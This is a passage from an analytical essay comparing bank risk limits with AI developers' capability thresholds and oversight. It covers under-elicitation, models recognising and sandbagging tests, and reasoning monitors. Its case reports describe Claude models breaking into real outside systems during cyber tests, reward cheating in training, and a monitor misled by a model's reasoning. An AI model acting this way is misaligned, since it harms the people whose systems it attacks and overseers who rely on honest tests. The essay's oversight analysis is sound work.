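Traders may set the daily prices themselves, but a group outside the dealing room must verify them at least monthly. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Accounting issues* (2026) adds that this group should find its own prices instead of asking the desk for them. A desk that is losing money has a reason to choose prices that understate its losses, as JPMorgan's traders did in 2012.

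### Assets without a market price

A fair comparison for capability tests includes both government bonds and bank assets that hardly anyone trades, such as a complicated contract written for a single customer. Banks value these rarely traded assets by mark-to-model, which means calculating a price from related prices they can observe. If nobody has traded a small company's bond for months, the bank might start from the price of a government bond and subtract an amount for the chance that the company fails.

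The Committee allows this only where a market price is unavailable, and expects extra caution. People outside the trading desk must develop or approve the model, and someone must test it independently. Senior managers should know which positions the bank values this way. The 2026 guidance also expects the bank to estimate the uncertainty in its valuations, in numbers where possible, and to tell the board about any material uncertainty. The board should decide how much of this uncertainty the bank will tolerate.

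An AI developer could adopt most of these rules, and Anthropic has applied something like the extra caution. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its then-current threshold for automated research. But it said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore did not rely on that conclusion alone and also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

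Banks still have an advantage, because when a bank sells the small company's bond, it can compare the sale price with its pricing model's estimate. A developer never gets a comparable figure for how dangerous an AI model is. The nearest equivalent is what users later manage to do with the model. A developer could record every dangerous ability that users discover and its own tests missed, and treat a growing list as a reason to distrust the tests, much as a bank distrusts its risk model when backtesting produces too many exceptions.

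### How often developers test

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required tests every three months. In the first year, Anthropic finished one round three days late, a minor delay, and said the extra time had let its staff do better tests. The company also found that the short interval led teams to test often rather than thoroughly, so in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. A bank can reprice a government bond in a second at almost no cost, so it can update the price often without making it less accurate.

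The 2024 policy also required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. This trigger makes sense because a model's ability depends more on its training than on the date. At the ninefold yearly growth assumed earlier, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months, so the six-month rule would usually apply first.

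The first policy had also called for a safety buffer, so that a model would still be below a threshold after a sixfold increase in effective compute. At ninefold yearly growth, that would cover almost ten months, well over the gap between tests. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 because nobody could predict well enough how abilities would grow. The buffer's purpose was still sound, because a company needs to stay further below its limit when it goes longer between measurements.

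Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and each covers its models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Just before a new report comes out, the last full assessment could therefore describe the models as they were seven months earlier. A bank would have valued its bonds about 145 times in that period. Anthropic shortens this gap for some models by publishing updates between reports. A model that nobody is retraining doesn't need a new test every day, but its original test score may have been wrong.

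### How hard the testers try

Unlike a market price, a model's test score depends on how well the testers do their work. If they give the model too little time or poor tools, they will underestimate what it can do, which is known as under-elicitation. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. The company thought this was unlikely to have caused a serious underestimate.

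*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much one of these choices matters. The researchers, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave models much larger token budgets than testers usually allow, let them submit answers repeatedly, and in some runs told them whether each answer was right. The table shows the average gain from the larger budget for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

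| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

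The gains varied a lot between models, and the mathematics test had only 12 problems, so the averages are rough. The cybersecurity results are more worrying. On 71 hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens. The testers therefore know only the minimum share of exercises these models can solve, and an attacker with a larger budget could learn before them how many the models can solve with more tokens.

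Newer models also made better use of large budgets. If a developer keeps testing with the same small budget, its scores will understate each new generation's ability by more than the last, just as the models approach dangerous thresholds. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a model's ability as a curve, with a score for each budget. A developer could then set its limit at the budget a realistic attacker could afford. The researchers deliberately used simple methods, so a determined expert could probably get more out of the same models.

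The elicitation method may matter even more than the choice of model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports that METR showed in 2024 that, on certain agent tasks, better elicitation made a much larger difference than moving to a newer model version. Anthropic's first policy set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation. The 2024 version instead required elicitation to match the effort expected of potential attackers, which is a better standard but would be much harder for an auditor to check.

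### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, whereas a bond's price doesn't depend on whether an auditor is watching. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were tests. Each model's score is the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking would score 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

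The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were each better at recognising tests than the same company's older models, and all three companies have since released stronger ones. But Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether they were being tested, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. Their study also didn't examine whether models act on what they recognise.

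Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied the behaviour of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its written reasoning suggested that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it suggested that the user was testing its boundaries. To check whether the reasoning caused the difference, they inserted such sentences into cases where the model hadn't mentioned a test. Ten of the 11 sentences moved its behaviour in the expected direction.

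The worst outcome for a capability threshold is sandbagging, in which a model does badly on purpose. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) found that telling models about an evaluation made them distort information less and take fewer risky actions, but also made them slightly more likely to underperform. A developer that looked only at the drop in distortion and risky actions would conclude that its model was safe, but the underperformance suggests that the model may also be more capable than its scores show.

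Other evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. Nobody can yet say how many points to add to a score to correct for this. A bank unsure of a valuation would still reduce it, and a developer could similarly assume its model is somewhat more capable than the score suggests. Li and colleagues propose that developers at least publish, next to each result, how easily models recognise the test.

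### New tools after the test

Even an accurate score goes out of date. A model's abilities depend partly on the prompts and tools that people use with it, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, and people keep improving both. Suppose a model working alone finds 40% of the flaws in a set of programs. A year later, someone releases free software that lets the model run each program and check for crashes, and it finds 60%. The model's risk has increased even though the developer hasn't changed it. The bond division in the earlier example had a similar problem when its VaR rose without a trade, but the bank discovered that the same day. The developer may not find out until it tests the model again.

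Developers also change models between tests. Anthropic gave the UK institute two versions of its Mythos Preview model in 2026. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the later version was the first model to complete both the institute's simulated network attacks. A limit based on the earlier version's result would have been out of date within weeks or months, even though the model's name had not changed.

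### What a developer can watch every day

Some information does arrive daily. In its 2024 plan for stronger safeguards, Anthropic described classifiers that check requests and answers in real time, slower checks afterwards, and a procedure for responding quickly to new jailbreaks. A company with such a system can count flagged requests, blocked answers and banned accounts every day. It can also track how many agents are running inside the company, how much computing power they use, which permissions they ask for, and how often monitors raise an alarm.

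These counts are easy to misread. Suppose a model receives 100 million requests a day, 100 of them dangerous. A classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless ones, so it flags 95 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones each day. If the number of dangerous requests doubled, total flags would rise by only about 0.1%, too little to notice.

A second check helps a lot. Anthropic suggested in its plan that a small, cheap model could scan everything and pass suspicious cases to a stronger one. Suppose the stronger model also catches 95% of the dangerous requests it sees and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the harmless ones. It would report about 190 cases a day, 90 of them dangerous. If dangerous requests doubled, it would report about 280, a rise of nearly half. A company could set a limit on the number of cases reported each day.

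It could then write a rule like a stop-loss. For example, if confirmed dangerous requests exceeded 250 a day, the company would automatically apply stricter filters until someone outside the product team had investigated. The 2024 plan came close. If Anthropic couldn't fix a jailbreak immediately, it could change the model's instructions to reinforce its safety rules, but the plan didn't set a number that would trigger the change.

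The number of blocked answers might fall because criminals have given up, or because they have found a jailbreak that the classifier misses. A company can test for this by sending its own disguised dangerous requests every day and counting how many get through. This count would be the closest thing to a daily market price because the company knows that every one of those requests should be blocked, but it would measure the safeguards and not the model's abilities.

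Daily signals also miss several of the worst risks. A patient attacker can spread harmless-looking requests over many accounts and weeks. A misaligned model may avoid behavior that would trigger an alarm. Counts of past requests don't reveal a dangerous ability that nobody has tried to use, so developers still need capability tests. Developers also get no signals from copies of the model that other people run on their own computers.

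Theft of the weights may leave traces. Anthropic's plan included monitoring who accesses the weights and planting fake weights that would set off an alarm if anyone accessed them. The alarm is useful only if it goes off before the thief has copied the real weights.

### Whether a release can be reversed

A price is most useful to someone who can still act on it. The bond trader can't recover what she has already lost, but on Tuesday evening she can sell to prevent further losses, or hedge if selling is difficult. The Federal Reserve warns, however, that in a crisis a bank may be unable to close out or hedge a position except at extremely unfavourable prices. Managers may therefore limit trading in markets where selling is hard, and the Basel Committee expects banks to value such positions more cautiously.

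A model that runs only on its developer's computers is fairly easy to restrict. The developer can tighten the filters, remove a tool, return to an older version or shut the model down, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These restrictions disrupt customers who depend on the model, and they don't stop attacks already written with it. But the developer can prevent most further harm within hours, so it can accept having to correct a mistaken test result after release.

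Nobody can recall published weights, so the developer can at most help others to hedge, for example by finding software flaws for them to fix.

The limit for published weights therefore has to be stricter. As an invented example, suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can score 60% on some test, attackers can get 12 points more out of it than the testers did, and new tools add another 5 points every six months. If the company hosts the model and will test it again in six months, it needs a margin of 17 points, so it can release a model that scores up to 43%. If it publishes the weights and expects people to use them for three years, it needs a margin of 42 points, which lowers the limit to 18%.

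This may be too strict, because defences improve too. If better defences raise the danger level by 3 points every six months, the two limits become 46% and 36%. The gap is smaller, but publishing still requires a lower limit as long as attackers' tools improve faster than defences.

Stolen weights are just as hard to recover, and a thief can copy a model as soon as it exists, possibly before anyone has finished testing it. A rule that applies only at release comes too late to prevent that theft, so the developer has to decide before training whether its security is good enough for the model it expects to produce.

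## Case reports: limits that were breached, raised or redrawn

Companies seldom publish what happened when someone inside them reached a limit. They mostly do so after an accident, an investigation or a controversial policy change, and limits that people quietly respect go unreported. A handful of cases can show how a limit fails and what people do when it prevents something they want to do, but not how often limits work or whether banks keep to theirs better than AI developers do.

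### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase had most of a limit hierarchy in place when it lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The loss came from its Chief Investment Office, which managed about $350 billion of deposits that the bank hadn't lent out. The office's London traders dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. Their trades were so large that rivals nicknamed one of them the London Whale. In the first three months of 2012, their portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion.

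The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructed the trades from nearly 90,000 documents and more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges. The bank's Chief Investment Office tracked its risk with five measures, and its traders exceeded the limits on all five. From January to April 2012, the office breached its limits and advisory levels more than 330 times.

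| Limit | What happened |
|---|---|
| VaR | Exceeded for four days in January, until the bank raised the limit and then changed the model |
| Loss if credit spreads widen by one basis point | Exceeded by 100% in January, 270% in early February and over 1,000% in mid-April |
| Loss if credit spreads widen by 10% | Exceeded repeatedly in March |
| Loss in a stress scenario | Exceeded repeatedly in March |
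| Stop-loss (advisory only) | Exceeded repeatedly in March |
| Concentration | The office had no such limit |

(A credit spread is the extra interest a company pays because it might not repay.)

The credit portfolio pushed VaR above both the office's $95 million limit and the bank-wide limit of $125 million. Senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, knew about the breach, and the bank temporarily raised the bank-wide limit to $140 million. Up to this point, the bank had followed the kind of procedure that the Volcker rule now requires, in which a named person approves an increase for a set time.

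Meanwhile the office's analysts had been working on a new VaR model, because they thought the old one overstated the risk. The bank adopted it in a hurry at the end of January, and the office's VaR fell overnight from $132 million to $66 million, even though the traders had sold nothing. The bank failed to lower the office's limit to match. This effectively doubled the limit, since the office could now take on positions with a VaR of about $190 million under the old model. In May the bank found that the new model contained formula errors and relied on figures typed in by hand, and it went back to the old one.

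The second limit in the table is the same kind as the invented bond trader's limit of $50,000 per basis point. The portfolio was at twice this limit in January and more than 11 times the limit by mid-April. Risk staff's excuse was that the measure suited the portfolio badly because it lumped together positions that behaved differently. Even if they were right, JPMorgan could have replaced the limit with a better one and stopped the position from growing in the meantime, but it did neither for months.

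In February another measure, which the bank used to calculate capital, indicated that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. One of the office's risk staff called the result "garbage". The measure estimated the loss in an exceptionally bad year, so the result's closeness to the actual loss is partly a coincidence, but it gave the right order of magnitude while there was still time to act.

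The traders also hid losses by choosing favourable prices for their positions. The staff who checked the prices accepted them because they fell between the market's buying and selling prices. The bank later reduced its reported first-quarter results by $660 million.

Most of these limits would pass four of the five tests set out at the start. They had a measured quantity, a ceiling, people who could approve an excess, and a model linking the office to the firm. They failed the fifth test, which covers what happens after a breach. Good measurement didn't help, because the bank treated each breach as a reason to question the measurement. The bank had never set a concentration limit for the office, although its investment bank had such limits. A concentration limit might have helped the most, because it would have capped position sizes without relying on a model that analysts could dispute.

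The OCC, the bank's outside supervisor, received reports that showed breaches but didn't investigate them. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended, among other things, that regulators investigate breaches of risk limits and any new model that substantially lowers a bank's measured risk. The second recommendation is more unusual and probably more useful for AI, where developers often revise both their tests and their thresholds.

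No AI developer has been through an inquiry of this kind. The AI cases below all concern Anthropic, largely because it publishes more than its competitors about its own mistakes and changes of mind. These cases are therefore poor evidence that it behaves worse.

### Anthropic redraws its thresholds

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out. The threshold at the time was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic said that crossing it would have required the company to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explaining how it had dealt with them.

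Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy. The new version dropped the entry-level threshold and kept a much higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. It also presented some of the strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry rather than as Anthropic's own obligations. One of these was Security Level 4, which was defined by the research organisation RAND and is meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. The new version no longer implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable.

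Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either, and a long laboratory trial hadn't settled the matter. The company had added safeguards as a precaution, but it couldn't use such unclear evidence to persuade governments or competitors to act. Second, the US government had shifted its priorities towards competitiveness and growth, and federal discussions of safety had made little progress. Third, the higher standards might be impossible for one company to meet alone. RAND describes its highest level, Security Level 5, as "currently not possible" without help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined the higher standards to be easy to meet, but that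 this would have defeated their purpose.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended it with less regret than the company expressed in its announcement. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, so it was probably less closely linked to Opus 4.6 than the two weeks between the announcements suggest. In his account, the old policy worked best when it set a hard but achievable goal. It got many separate teams to cooperate on making Claude resistant to jailbreaks for biological and chemical weapons, which they might otherwise have left to others. But he says the company couldn't have met the next set of goals without stopping development, perhaps for years. Staff could gamble on unlikely breakthroughs, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the deadline didn't arrive.

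Karnofsky also writes that the higher of the old thresholds put people under strong pressure to find that a model had not crossed them. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one, it would have had to slow down or stop, which would have greatly harmed the company and, in Karnofsky's view, done little good for anyone else. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but wanted to remove it.

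Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, were critical of the change at first but became more favourable as they studied it. They work at the research institute GovAI but write in a personal capacity. They note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections and that its old promise to pause always had exceptions. The first version of the policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version allowed this whenever a competitor had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund think Anthropic would probably have used this clause rather than pause. That would have given the company a reason to argue that its model added little risk even when it added a lot, so they prefer an open change of policy.

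Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Anthropic will draw much less if it finds the danger too high in a Risk Report and then justifies going ahead. Other companies may also copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Williams and Freund suggest commitments that Anthropic could have kept on its own, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases models above a certain level of ability.

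Williams and Freund describe other critics who reacted more strongly. Some felt that Anthropic had let people believe the promise was binding and never corrected them, so they now trust its new commitments less. Some also dispute the company's account of the past and maintain that the original commitment was stronger than its defenders now suggest. Karnofsky holds Anthropic responsible for the impression that the promise was binding, but rejects the idea that a policy like this should be almost impossible to revise.

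Anthropic's rewrite did resemble raising a limit. As models approached a ceiling Anthropic had set, the company replaced it with a higher one, and no outside body had to approve the change. The rewrite went further than JPMorgan's increase in one respect, because it also weakened what would happen at the new threshold. A bank that raises a VaR limit from $125 million to $140 million still has to act at $140 million.

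The two cases also differ in important ways. JPMorgan changed its model while it was in breach and left the change out of what it told investors. Anthropic dropped its threshold before finding that any model had crossed it, and it announced the change and published its reasons. It also began publishing reports on the risk from all its models, including some it uses only internally, which gives outsiders more to criticise. It promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards work better, if it can do so at a similar cost.

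Karnofsky's point about pressure seems right. JPMorgan's analysts, for example, went looking for a less restrictive VaR model just when the old one was constraining its traders. But banks usually respond to that pressure by giving the measurement to someone with nothing to gain from the result. Anthropic could have kept a consequence at the lower threshold and let an outside group decide whether a model had crossed it. This wouldn't have solved the problem of competitors or made Security Level 5 possible, but it would have dealt with the distorted judgements and given up less than removing the consequence did.

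The effect of the change on Anthropic's conduct is still hard to judge. In April the company added a clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and its delays later in the year suggest that it sometimes will. But it can also decide not to pause, and there may be no record of that decision.

### Models that left their tests

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In each test, the model's task was to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden information. The environments came from Irregular, a company that builds such tests, and were wrongly left connected to the internet.

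The search had missed some runs. In August, while preparing records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million records of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. (The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own tests, in which it had given the model internet access on purpose.)

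The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those searched. That figure means little as a rate, because four of the six runs came from the same test and attacked the same target. Those four are closer to one event than to four. The connection was also an accident, and nobody knows how often it will recur.

The models breached no clear limit. None of Anthropic's thresholds applied, because none of them concerns cyberattacks, and the February rewrite had removed the old policy's references to cyber operations. Anthropic found that the test instructions falsely stated that each model had no internet access and never specified which systems it was allowed to attack. The only limit was in the test environment's settings, which were wrong.

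Suppose the invented bank trains new traders on a simulator and tells them that their orders don't reach the market, but a technician has connected the simulator to the real one. A trainee who sells $500 million of bonds hasn't broken a position limit, because nobody gave her one. The bank would blame the technician first, but it would also question the trainee if she had noticed real confirmations arriving and kept selling.

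In July, Anthropic described the incidents mainly as operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew this explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour to two kinds of misalignment: the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

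The models also differed in how they responded to a boundary. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, so a written limit would probably have helped. Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on even when the researchers made the evidence of a real target clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but it didn't stop in most reruns, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

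Anthropic's response went further than anything that followed JPMorgan's 330 breaches before the bank's losses became public. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, and part of that was still on hold at the end of August. It built a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Partners who test models without the usual safeguards now have to check that the environment is sealed, define what the model may attack, and phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as facts. METR also agreed to investigate, with access to staff and confidential records.

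Anthropic thus wrote the limit after the breach. It admits that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, and that its checks before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. Detection was also slow by a bank's standards. A trader's breach appears in the next limit report, but the January incident was discovered only after about seven months.

Two details of Anthropic's case resemble JPMorgan's more closely. In the spring, Anthropic's automated checks were flagging faulty training environments, such as those in which a model could earn rewards by cheating. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed these warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use too long. By then, the company had been producing environments faster than it could vet them. The reviewers may have had honest reasons each time, as JPMorgan's risk staff may have had, but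 a control is weak if people can dismiss its warnings when they are under pressure of work.

Anthropic also ran a new monitor, which reads models' written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, on the records of the incidents. It missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the target as simulated. JPMorgan's price checkers had similarly accepted figures from the traders they were checking. Anthropic's other new monitors, which block harmful actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

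In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic hasn't set a maximum acceptable rate. If it did, the rate would be a useful key risk indicator, though Anthropic cautions that behaviour in a simulation may not carry over to the real world.

### The August Risk Report and its outside review

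Anthropic published its second full Risk Report in August 2026, covering its models as of July 15. It raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The most capable model in the report, which Anthropic used only internally, was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5.

The report also disclosed several lapses. In one, listed in the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Others occurred in training. For example, Anthropic had let its grading process influence models' written reasoning, which may teach a model to conceal what it is thinking. The unmonitored agents are the lapse most like a trader exceeding her authority. A bank would grade such a breach by size, but outsiders cannot do so here because there is no published cap on how many agents may run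 unmonitored, or for how long.

The change of rating has the same problem. Anthropic's policy doesn't state how much risk is acceptable in total or which rating would be too high, so readers can't tell how much of that total the move from "very low" to "low" uses up.

METR reviewed the misalignment section and published its conclusions on October 20. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but it based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

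A hypothetical example shows why the reason for the rating matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 0.1% chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The risk is 0.2 × 0.001 × 0.5, or 1 in 10,000. If the next model is much more capable and its chance of being able to cause a catastrophe rises to 10%, the risk becomes 1 in 100, even though the model's goals and the safeguards are no worse than before. The equivalent for a bank would be a low VaR because it held few bonds, when nobody had shown that its hedges worked. Its risk managers would want the hedges tested before the desk bought more bonds.

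METR had reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the company's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. For Opus 4.6, METR (2026) reviewed a version of the report dated February 11 and then a revised version that it received on March 3, so the company was willing to revise the report during the review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in the revised version generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help. The October verdict is harsher, but it concerns the harder question of whether the company had enough evidence, not whether it presented that evidence clearly.

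METR does part of what independent reviewers do at a bank. It sees material that the public doesn't. In October, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. METR can also compare companies, as bank supervisors do. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise.

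METR can't check the answer the way a bank's reviewers can, by finding their own prices and backtesting the VaR model. It has to judge whether an argument is convincing, and two competent reviewers might reach different conclusions from the same evidence, with nothing to show later which was right.

METR also has no power to enforce its findings. If backtesting goes badly enough, a bank's capital requirement rises whether or not its managers agree with the result. When METR finds a report inadequate, Anthropic can improve the next one or ignore the criticism, and its models stay in use either way. A rule could attach a consequence to the review, for example by barring a company from using a more capable model internally until a reviewer has accepted its evidence on misalignment. Such a rule might not be enough, since JPMorgan's supervisor had both the breach reports and the power to act on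 them, and the portfolio kept growing.

The review also came late for a conclusion that rested on limited capabilities. METR published it 97 days after the date Anthropic's report covered. By then, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.
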